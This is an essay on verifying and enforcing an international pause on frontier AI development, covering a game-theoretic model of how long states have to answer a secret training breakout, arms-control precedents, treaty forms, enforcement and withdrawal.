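Whistleblowers and interviews help only if people know about the project. AI could let five people do the work of 50, which would leave far fewer who might report it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports early signs of such help. Contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

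Scher accepts that once AI is good enough at research, a secret project will need only compute. He proposes monitoring inference, restricting which models can run on chips, and keeping capable models from spreading. But inspectors can apply the first two measures only to chips they have found, and Scher doubts that company security could keep a well-resourced state from stealing a model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that automated research could also weaken compute limits faster. Epoch AI is more doubtful, because AI researchers might still need large training runs to make rapid progress, but its analysis still gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. To hold capability constant after such a jump, states would have to cut a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁰, which one H100 could reach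 in about three days.

This is a greater danger for the conditional treaty than for an immediate halt, because developers could keep training better AI researchers until the trigger was met. The AISIs could reduce the danger by treating the ability to automate AI research as grounds for a pause, and by requiring strong security for model weights well before a model had that ability. Neither step would help if a state had already stolen the weights and hidden enough chips to run them.

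## Whether a violation could be answered in time

If state B's inspectors discover that state A has secretly resumed training M, B's response window is the time it has to restart its own programme before A gains a decisive lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long this window might be, as a test for Plan A and similar agreements. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, concludes that the window shrinks even while both countries comply, because they keep adding chips, and that enough monitoring to deter cheating would eventually cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

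### If one country stops alone

Gan models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower improves its AI through its own research and by learning from the leader, which he calls diffusion. Each month it learns enough to close about 10.6% of the remaining gap, and at first this accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it each month, so it has to rely more on its own research.

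Suppose the follower's own research adds a fixed amount a each month, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap, and the gap is G when the leader stops. The follower catches up after T months:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

If diffusion initially contributes four times as much as the follower's own research (δG/a = 4), T is about twice the original lag, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months. In the full model, research also speeds up as AI improves and as compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. He chose the remaining numbers so that the follower would still need 12 months. MIRI's estimate for the nearest Chinese company is shorter, at around six months.

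A leader that stopped alone would therefore lose its lead within a year. In the simulation, a race at full speed has an 80% chance of ending in a global catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the chance falls to 29%, and if both countries pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. A mutual pause is better mainly because it can last longer, and a 24-month pause lowers the chance to 7%. But these figures depend on the assumption that the first country to build AI better than the top human experts also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

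Slowing down unilaterally can be worse than racing. Gan simulates a rule, much like Amodei's speed limit, that makes the leader's researchers use a model from some months earlier. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but it raises the global risk from 80% to 87% when a follower is racing. A monthly ceiling on risk raises the global risk to 97%. Both rules slow the leader most when its models are most capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous time. The global risk falls to 41% if the leader instead spreads the delay more evenly, by always using 5% of its compute for capabilities research and 25% for safety.

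Fear of the technology may not stop a race either. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms that may face danger from existing technology even if they stop. In that case, firms hold back only if the danger grows as they advance. If the danger is severe but constant, they keep racing because they have little left to protect.

### What each country gains from a mutual pause

Gan gives both countries the same payoffs, in arbitrary units:

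| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Both get 2.5 | Leader gets 0.6, follower gets 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader gets 3.2, follower gets 0.6 | Both get 1.0 |

To calculate these, he values survival at 1 and control over AI at 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs follow:

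- Cooperation: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Successful breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If its rival pauses, it gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries act in their own interest by advancing and each gets 1.0, when each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

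Monitoring can change this because a country that discovers a breakout in time gets a higher payoff from restarting its own programme (1.0) than from waiting (0.6). Its rival should therefore expect it to restart.

### How much monitoring a pause needs

Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would find a secret programme, and w the response window in months. Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, so the chance that inspectors find nothing in time is e^(−mw). The cheating country then gets 3.2. If inspectors do find the programme in time, both countries race and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

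3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, and therefore

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27m. A country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept the agreement only if 27m is at most 1.5, which limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

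At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. During the pause, both countries keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research. If the follower later violates the pause by training in secret, it has more compute to use, but the leader's best model is no more capable than before. The follower would therefore catch up in less than 12 months, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

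The table shows how this affects the agreement. Its last column, calculated from the same formula, gives the chance that a breakout would succeed if the countries bought 0.056 findings a month, the most they would pay for.

| Months into the pause | Window (months) | Findings needed a month | Payoff after monitoring costs | Does cooperation hold? | Breakout succeeds at maximum monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
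| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes | 51% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes | 57% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 | Yes | 62% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes | 67% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No | 73% |

The window for detecting a violation in time to respond shrinks during the pause. Inspectors who took ten months to find a violation would be in time at the start but too late a year later. By month 18.9, the window is down to 6.89 months. After that, the countries could still monitor each other closely enough to deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

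This is a weak form of deterrence. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout still succeeds about 68% of the time (1.5/2.2). At the start, inspectors would need 31 months on average to find a secret programme. In the model, monitoring deters cheating only because a country loses 1.5 if it fails and gains 0.7 if it succeeds, so the expected loss (0.32 × 1.5) is about the same as the expected gain (0.68 × 0.7). A government that was overconfident about its ability to hide a programme, or that valued control over AI more than Gan assumes, might cheat anyway.

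People who want a treaty to prevent loss of control would presumably want a breakout to fail most of the time. To keep its chance of success to 10%, inspectors would need to make ln(10)/12, or 0.19, findings a month at the start. This is more than three times the rate the countries would pay for. They would pay for that much monitoring only if it cost less than a third as much.

### How the parties could gain time

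If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could afford twice as much of it and would need a window of only 3.45 months. Cooperation would then hold for as long as Gan's model applies, which is through month 31.8. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and by month 31.8 the follower could no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. The 2025 conditional treaty has no scheduled restart, so the window would keep shrinking there. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, which is longer than the one they have at the start.

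It would also help if the agreement required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors checked that it did. In the simulation, this cuts the risk during a 36-month mutual pause by 32%, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same percentage cut to the 10% risk in his payoffs, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to about 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so cooperation holds until month 25.5. The countries would still gain time unless checking the research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

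Slow decisions would use up much of this time. Cooperation lasts only until month 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. In M's case, the AISIs and state A might have spent two months comparing results and drafting an order. If states took as long to answer a breakout, the workable pause would be eight months shorter. They should therefore agree in advance on what counts as a finding and what each may do after one. They could also require faster detection as the pause went on.

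Slower growth in compute would address the cause of the problem. In this model, the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing, whereas cooperation would fail at month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of six. A treaty could come close to stopping growth by limiting new chips or by allowing only inference chips.

The leader could also protect its research methods better. Halving the rate at which they spread would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, compared with 13.5 if the follower's own research were 25% slower. But such secrecy conflicts with Plan A's requirement for transparent research, because the follower can learn from the same openness that helps inspectors.

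### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan says that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and that the other payoff inputs are also illustrative. If he changes only the risks, using the much higher ones from his simulation, where a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather tolerate a breakout than race. The follower knows this, so at first no amount of monitoring deters it. By month 6.1, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the leader's threat to restart credible. Cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

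Cooperation also fails if the danger is milder. If full-speed development by the leader has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the leader would respond to a breakout at any time, but both countries gain less from pausing. Cooperation then fails almost immediately, at month 0.1, or at month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The finding that growing compute shortens the window is more robust because it doesn't depend on the payoffs.

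Even a temporary lead also counts as decisive in the model. If the follower breaks out at the start and the leader does nothing for 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader's paused models. It then has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability and date. Once the leader restarts, it is still the first to reach AI better than the top human experts, at month 39.6. The breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can exploit its lead before then, perhaps through a cyberattack or military pressure. If winning means reaching that level first, the leader could respond much later and still win.

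The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and Gan describes them as judgements in a worked example. The project's range for the lag is four to eight months. With a 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lag would mean that 94% of the follower's progress initially came from diffusion, and an eight-month lag would mean 58%. Nobody has measured this share directly.

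Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, but real ones sometimes would. A compliant country might then face a rival that had restarted because of the false alarm. The model also covers one decision at a time, so the countries can't build a reputation for keeping their word. Gan acknowledges that false alarms could make cooperation harder and that repeated dealings could make it easier.

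### Rivals of more equal strength

In the main example, the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. The table shows what happens if the follower has more compute, and so depends less on diffusion, but remains six months behind. The follower starts out at the same pace in every row except the last, where it has as much compute as the leader and starts out faster. The first column converts the relative research speeds that Gan reports into compute, using his assumption that four times the compute doubles the pace.

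| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Window at the start (months) | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| 50% | None | 6.0 | Never holds |
| 100% | None | 4.4 | Never holds |

Epoch AI's estimates imply that China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. In this model, if China had a tenth of the leader's compute and used it equally well, cooperation would fail between month 2.5 and month 8. The comparison is rough, because China can also rent chips abroad and both countries divide their compute among several companies. Anthropic wants democracies to preserve what it calls their substantial lead in compute, which in the model would give the leader more time to respond.

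A lead can also make the follower less willing to cooperate. If the leader would win 55% of the control over AI in a race instead of 50%, the follower expects less from both racing and cooperating, but just as much from a successful breakout. Cheating therefore becomes more tempting, and cooperation fails at month 10.8, or at month 2.9 if the leader would win 60%. An agreement that promised the follower a larger share of control would last longer.

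If the two countries' models are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead, so nobody can answer before it takes the lead. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. Suppose a cheat needs to make as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in the first D months after the pause began. If it breaks out d months into the pause, the window is

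w = (12 / ln 2) × ln(1 + (2^(D/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12))

If 12 months of progress are decisive (D = 12), the window for answering a violation is 12 months at the start and about 7.0 months a year later, because research capacity has doubled by then. Cooperation holds until month 12.4. It holds only until month 5.7 if nine months of progress are decisive, and never holds if six months are. Equal rivals would probably need cheaper monitoring before they could begin a pause.

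The main example also fixes the follower's time to respond to a breakout by the leader at 12 months, even though the leader's compute grows too. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the follower's response time becomes too short first, and cooperation again fails at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

All these calculations are pessimistic in assuming that the cheat secretly runs its normal research programme with its normal compute. A country whose chips are under inspection could use only the ones it had hidden. By Gan's formula for a rival without diffusion, a country six months behind with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months. With a tenth of those chips it would need about 11 months, and with 1% about 24. Inspectors could therefore lengthen the response window by finding most of the chips, even if they never found the secret programme.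 If governments also kept new chips from reaching hidden sites, more compute would no longer shorten the window, although better algorithms still could.

### Inspections that endanger the inspected state

Governments may reject inspections they could easily afford, because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn things that help their own country win a war or an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. If deterring a country from cheating requires more access than that country can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

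Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, an agreement would always be possible in their model, however tempting cheating was. If one country cheated under perfect monitoring, the other would learn of it at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. Until then, both would save the cost of arming. They ignore the financial cost of monitoring because it is usually tiny compared with the cost of weapons or war. Gan instead counts only the resources that monitoring requires.

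A real treaty would face both limits. If fear of spying kept monitoring to 0.04 findings a month, even though the countries could afford 0.056, they would need a window of 0.383/0.04, or 9.6 months. In the main example, cooperation would then fail after about eight months instead of 18.9.

Iraq is the clearest case in Coe and Vaynman's evidence. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. It had a reason to refuse access even with no weapons to hide, because the agency that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. American officials took the refusals as evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

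States have reached agreements when they could check compliance without learning much else. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to limit armies and aircraft. Checking those limits would have required inspecting civilian factories that could switch to military production, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war materials had fallen.

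In the 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later decided that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The treaty instead relied on narrower checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

AI data centres are more like the aircraft factories than the battleships, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, and the centres may hold company and military secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster that would release only a pass or a fail. The cluster is an attempt to build something like the missile sensor.

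Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors or better monitoring from outside a country's borders could ease the problem. But a country may fear that its rival has infiltrated the inspectors, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) adds that technologies such as small satellites and AI can make arms control harder if they improve spying as well as monitoring. An agreement on AI would probably be easier to reach with devices that can check only one thing than with devices that collect as much data as possible.

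### What rivals learn about each other

Monitoring could also show each country how capable its rival's AI is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how this knowledge affects a race between two states. Each state decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the winner then uses a technology that might cause a disaster for both. The paper compares states that know only their own capability with states that also know their rival's.

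Whether knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer depends on how decisive a small advantage is. If luck matters a lot, this knowledge usually makes the race safer, because states that find they are far apart compete less. If even a small advantage almost guarantees victory, states that find they are close may drastically cut safety to get ahead, so secrecy can be safer. Greater hostility makes the race more dangerous in either case.

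Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957, Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented part of that race. The public launch of Sputnik, by contrast, started the space race by showing that the two countries were close. These examples fit the model but don't test it, because other pressures also drove both races.

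The worst case for an AI pause would be two closely matched countries that both think a small lead would be decisive. They would have the least time to respond to a breakout, and if the agreement collapsed, what they had learned through inspections might make the race that followed more reckless. But Emery-Xu and colleagues don't model agreements, and they note that information can also help states cooperate by letting them respond to each other's behaviour.

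*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses a related model, suggests that information about who is ahead could matter most when a follower catches up with the leader. In that model, if the follower is not very capable, or the two rivals are only moderately hostile, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A leader that learned it was about to lose its lead would therefore have good reason to worry, even if the follower had been cautious until then.

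Inspectors could avoid some of this danger by reporting only whether a country had kept the agreement, not how capable its models were. That would suit MIRI's cap, because inspectors can check the size of a training run without testing the model. It would be harder under the conditional treaty, because the AISIs have to compare evidence about what a model can do before ordering a pause.

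## Legal form, incentives, enforcement and withdrawal

A state that discovers a breakout may have only months to respond, so it matters who can declare a violation, how quickly, and what the other parties may then do. These rules depend partly on the legal form of the agreement.

### Five legal forms

The quickest binding form would probably be a treaty between the United States and China alone, since only two governments would have to agree. It could still take years. According to MIRI, START I, which cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of on-and-off negotiation before it was signed in 1991, and it did not take effect until 1994. In the United States, a formal treaty also needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A president can avoid that vote with a less formal deal, but a successor can then drop it more easily, as Donald Trump did in 2018 when he withdrew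 from the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme.

A bilateral treaty would leave other countries free to continue developing AI. MIRI guesses that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developers would catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would have to recruit more members before then.

A multilateral treaty with its own agency could cover far more states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, has 191 parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Governments built this system in stages: they approved the agency's statute in 1956 and agreed on the NPT, which expanded the agency's mandate, in 1968.

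In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) recommend a framework convention, a treaty that begins with broad duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. They fear that the United States and its allies might otherwise sign one AI treaty while China and developing countries signed another. Vague common duties could bring both groups into one system. Negotiators could also learn more about AI before settling the details, which is useful because states rarely manage to amend a large treaty. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) makes a similar proposal and lists nine possible protocols, including one on risks to public safety and security.

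The drawback is delay. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. States moved much faster on ozone, concluding the Montreal Protocol less than three years after its parent convention, and the two took effect four months apart. To limit delays, Villalobos and Maas propose naming the protocols in the convention, setting deadlines for negotiating them, and writing detailed rules immediately wherever states already agree.

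But states agree least about a duty to pause, so it might well end up in a late protocol. Framework conventions also usually bind each party whatever the others do, while most governments would accept a pause only if their rivals paused too. The protocol would therefore need a clause releasing a party from its duty when another party breaks the agreement.

Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify whole states instead of individual companies. The organisation could start without a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues explain that a certified state would have to meet common standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. These restrictions might put strong pressure on small states, but few countries could do without American AI if the United States refused to take part.

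Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, and Huw Roberts and colleagues, doubt that states will agree on a new treaty or institution soon. They favour strengthening existing organisations and summits. Klein and Patrick expect different groups of states to join different initiatives, while Roberts and colleagues think an expert body could informally lead the work by identifying common goals. Such coordination could begin immediately and produce shared testing methods for a later treaty. But a government that regretted a voluntary pause could end it without breaking any law.

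| Form | Likely speed | Binding | Reach | Main problem for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China treaty | Possibly years, but with the fewest governments to satisfy | Yes | Two states | Developers elsewhere can continue |
| Multilateral treaty with an agency | Years | Yes | Potentially almost all states | Wide negotiations may weaken the terms |
| Framework convention | Protocols may take decades | Yes, but vague at first | Potentially almost all states | The duty to pause may come too late |
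| Certification of states | Could start without a treaty | Through national laws and trade limits | States that need access to members' markets | Little leverage over the United States or China |
| Non-binding coordination | Immediate | No | Any willing state | Any participant can resume work |

A conditional pause would probably work best as a US–China treaty that other states could join, with an agency taking on more of the inspections as membership grew. A framework convention could cover standards and benefit sharing in parallel, without delaying the pause.

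### Which treaties achieve their aims

Most treaties have had no measurable success, according to a 2022 study in PNAS by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. The team reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work* that only about 82 of these had enough detail for a combined analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

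The researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This put outcomes as different as pollution and child labour on one scale. A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, but not how much good a treaty did.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. They found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

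These findings raise doubts about the conditional treaty, which has detailed oversight but leaves enforcement to its members. In Gan's model, too, monitoring deters cheating only because the other country would respond. The findings don't rule out that inspections help, because many of the treaties compared had no serious penalty for what inspectors found. States may also accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case enforcement would explain less of those treaties' success.

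The study excluded bilateral treaties, so it offers no direct evidence about a US–China pact. Its averages also obscure some successes. According to *Lessons for COP30*, the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, phased out 98% of the substances that deplete the ozone layer.

The researchers also found signs that treaties negotiated by larger groups had weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators diluted the terms to satisfy everyone. That favours starting with a few states. Effects were larger around signing than at ratification or when a treaty entered into force. This is awkward for a conditional treaty, because its most burdensome duty might not begin until years after signing.

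The researchers found the worst results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with poorer human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. A government could sign a conditional AI treaty for the same rewards, since signing would require little of it until the trigger was met.

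### Conditional duties in earlier agreements

Many treaties contain conditions. The Paris Agreement, for example, took effect only after at least 55 parties with at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions had joined. Such a rule protects early members from bearing the costs while large competitors stay out.

An AI treaty could use shares of compute instead of emissions, but a percentage alone wouldn't be enough. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, so the other states could meet an 85% requirement without it. The treaty should therefore name the United States and China as necessary members, but not many other states. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and still has not taken effect because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

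The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten the schedule for a chemical it already controls without renegotiating the treaty. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change normally binds every party six months after formal notice, without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that states must ratify.

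Negotiators of an AI treaty could divide their rules in the same way, with a fast procedure for lowering a compute threshold and a slower one for adding new kinds of restriction. At the rate of algorithmic progress MIRI assumes, a threshold would be about 1.7 times too high after six months, but 27 times too high if states needed three years to ratify a change. MIRI's draft goes further and would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

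The "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran is the closest precedent for an automatic trigger. When the Security Council lifted those sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, it let any participant in the deal complain of serious non-performance. The sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Since any permanent member could veto that vote, Russia or China could not protect Iran with its own veto.

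Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before their right to make one expired. The council failed to pass a resolution that would have continued the relief, and a late attempt by Russia and China to extend it by six months also failed. The sanctions returned on 28 September, but Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them. The mechanism had prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it could not make every state enforce them.

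An AI treaty could copy this by letting a reasoned finding from the AISIs start a pause automatically unless the parties voted to stop it. No single state could then block a pause, although rivals might abuse the mechanism. The treaty would also have to specify who could use it. In 2020 the United States tried to restore the sanctions on Iran after leaving the nuclear deal, and most members of the Security Council said it no longer had the right to do so.

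### What weapons inspections can teach

The IAEA began by checking the nuclear material that states declared. Under a model agreement from 1997, its inspectors can also look for undeclared material and interview operators. They still depend on member states for intelligence, as they did when they suspected North Korea of hiding plutonium production and requested a special inspection in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and the inspectors had no power to force their way in.

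START I relied on the two parties to inspect each other. It limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years. It also banned long-range missiles from space-launch sites so that inspectors could more easily distinguish them from civilian rockets. MIRI similarly proposes that states keep AI chips apart from most other computers, so that inspectors have fewer machines to examine.

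No state has used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, possibly because accusing another state harms relations with it and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser. The convention's executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. MIRI says it modelled its proposed inspections on this procedure, but its Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. An AI treaty should keep the convention's voting rule and also require some routine surprise visits, which can happen without an accusation.

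The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets. The parties have since relied largely on voluntary exchanges of information. An AI treaty that left verification for later might never get it either, because a data centre, like a biology laboratory, can do both permitted and forbidden work.

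AI is harder to inspect than these weapons. Inspectors can count chips much as nuclear inspectors measure uranium, but a state can copy a model's weights without leaving a gap in any inventory. A company can resume a paused training run as soon as it has chips and a saved copy, whereas replacing a destroyed missile takes time and factories. Better algorithms may also soon let a small cluster do what once took a large one, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly.

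Private companies own most of the chips and employ most of the experts, so governments would have to control their own industries before they could make credible promises to each other. The United States passed a law in 1998 requiring its companies to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI treaty should require countries to pass similar laws before it takes effect, because a legislature may be slow to act after the AISIs have found a dangerous model.

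### Reasons to join

States that fear uncontrolled AI already have a reason to join. Others may need something in return. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives, and also discuss joint research.

Villalobos and Maas suggest making access to members' markets conditional on meeting international standards for risk management. Companies might then follow the standards even if their own government had not joined, as many foreign companies follow EU rules to sell in the EU. The Montreal Protocol used a similar incentive by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with states that had not joined. Its parties also created a fund to help developing countries pay for compliance.

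Sharing the benefits of AI would appeal most to countries without leading AI companies. Leading states might also like it because it could increase their share of the global market. The NPT offers comparable help with peaceful nuclear technology, but such help can be diverted to weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. An AI treaty could reduce this danger by giving members cheap access to approved models in monitored data centres instead of giving them chips or weights. The owners could then cut off access if a member cheated.

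Joint research might attract specialists to the treaty's institutions, but it would also spread knowledge that a cheating party could use. For China, the most attractive offer might be to ease American chip export controls in return for inspections. Washington would be reluctant, because the extra chips would help China catch up if the treaty collapsed. But in Gan's model, promising the follower a larger share of control makes an agreement last longer, which suggests the offer might still be worthwhile.

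None of these incentives is likely to compensate a leading AI power for a long pause. They are better suited to recruiting other states once the United States and China have their own reasons to pause.

### Responses to a violation

Scholefield and colleagues don't say what the other parties may do if a state refuses to stop forbidden work in its territory. Under MIRI's draft, an accused state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. If the Executive Council then called for a challenge inspection, the state would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors.

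The rules allow up to six days before an inspector arrives, not counting the council's deliberations. In the earlier example, the company needed less than twelve days to finish training M on 100,000 chips, so half of that time could pass before the inspection. The state should therefore have to suspend the disputed work as soon as it receives a credible complaint.

If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the violating state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Protective Actions include hacking to sabotage AI facilities, seizing chips and attacking facilities with military force. Except in emergencies, states would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. An attacking state would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it could not use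 the attack to take territory or change a government.

Because the draft requires the council to reach consensus, the council could not find China in violation without China's consent. But any single party with credible evidence could take Protective Actions, which the council would review only afterwards. The United States could therefore attack a Chinese data centre more easily than the council could sanction China. An accused state should lose its vote in its own case.

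MIRI's precedents for using force include the cyberattack that damaged Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack on the United States or China could lead to nuclear war, so a threat to attack either would be hard to believe. If one of them broke the treaty, the other could more credibly respond by restarting its own halted programme, though this would bring back the danger that the treaty was meant to prevent.

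The parties could agree to use smaller penalties first, such as stopping chip deliveries to the violator, closing their cloud services to it or excluding its AI products from their markets. Expelling the violator from the treaty would make little sense, because it would free it from its duty to pause.

### Leaving the treaty

Under MIRI's draft, a state could withdraw if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

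MIRI admits that these conditions go beyond the precedents it found. A state that left in order to race would have a strong incentive to keep its chips and ignore the conditions. North Korea left the NPT and later tested a nuclear weapon, in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not make it give up its programme. The conditions could also discourage cautious governments from joining, because they would lose much of their AI industry if they later withdrew.

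A milder rule might let a departing state keep its chips, provided it continued to observe the pause and admit inspectors until its notice period ended. The other states would then have time to negotiate or prepare their own programmes. If the departing state expelled the inspectors early, the others could treat that as a breakout without having to find a secret training run.

Scholefield and colleagues include no withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a state can leave a treaty that lacks such a clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give at least 12 months' notice. An explicit clause would be safer for a conditional treaty. A government would be most tempted to leave just after the AISIs had found its best model dangerous, so notice given after the trigger should not end its duty to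 keep that model on hold.

### States outside the treaty

MIRI's proposal would have members deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that did not join. Only members could operate large clusters, and only under supervision. This is stricter than the NPT, which did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel from acquiring nuclear weapons as non-members. Denying chips and equipment could work well while a few companies control the supply of chips, but it would not remove chips that non-members already had. Members would also have to stop non-members from renting compute abroad.

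Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly join a treaty that China had signed. MIRI points to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Similar arrangements could open its chip factories to inspection.

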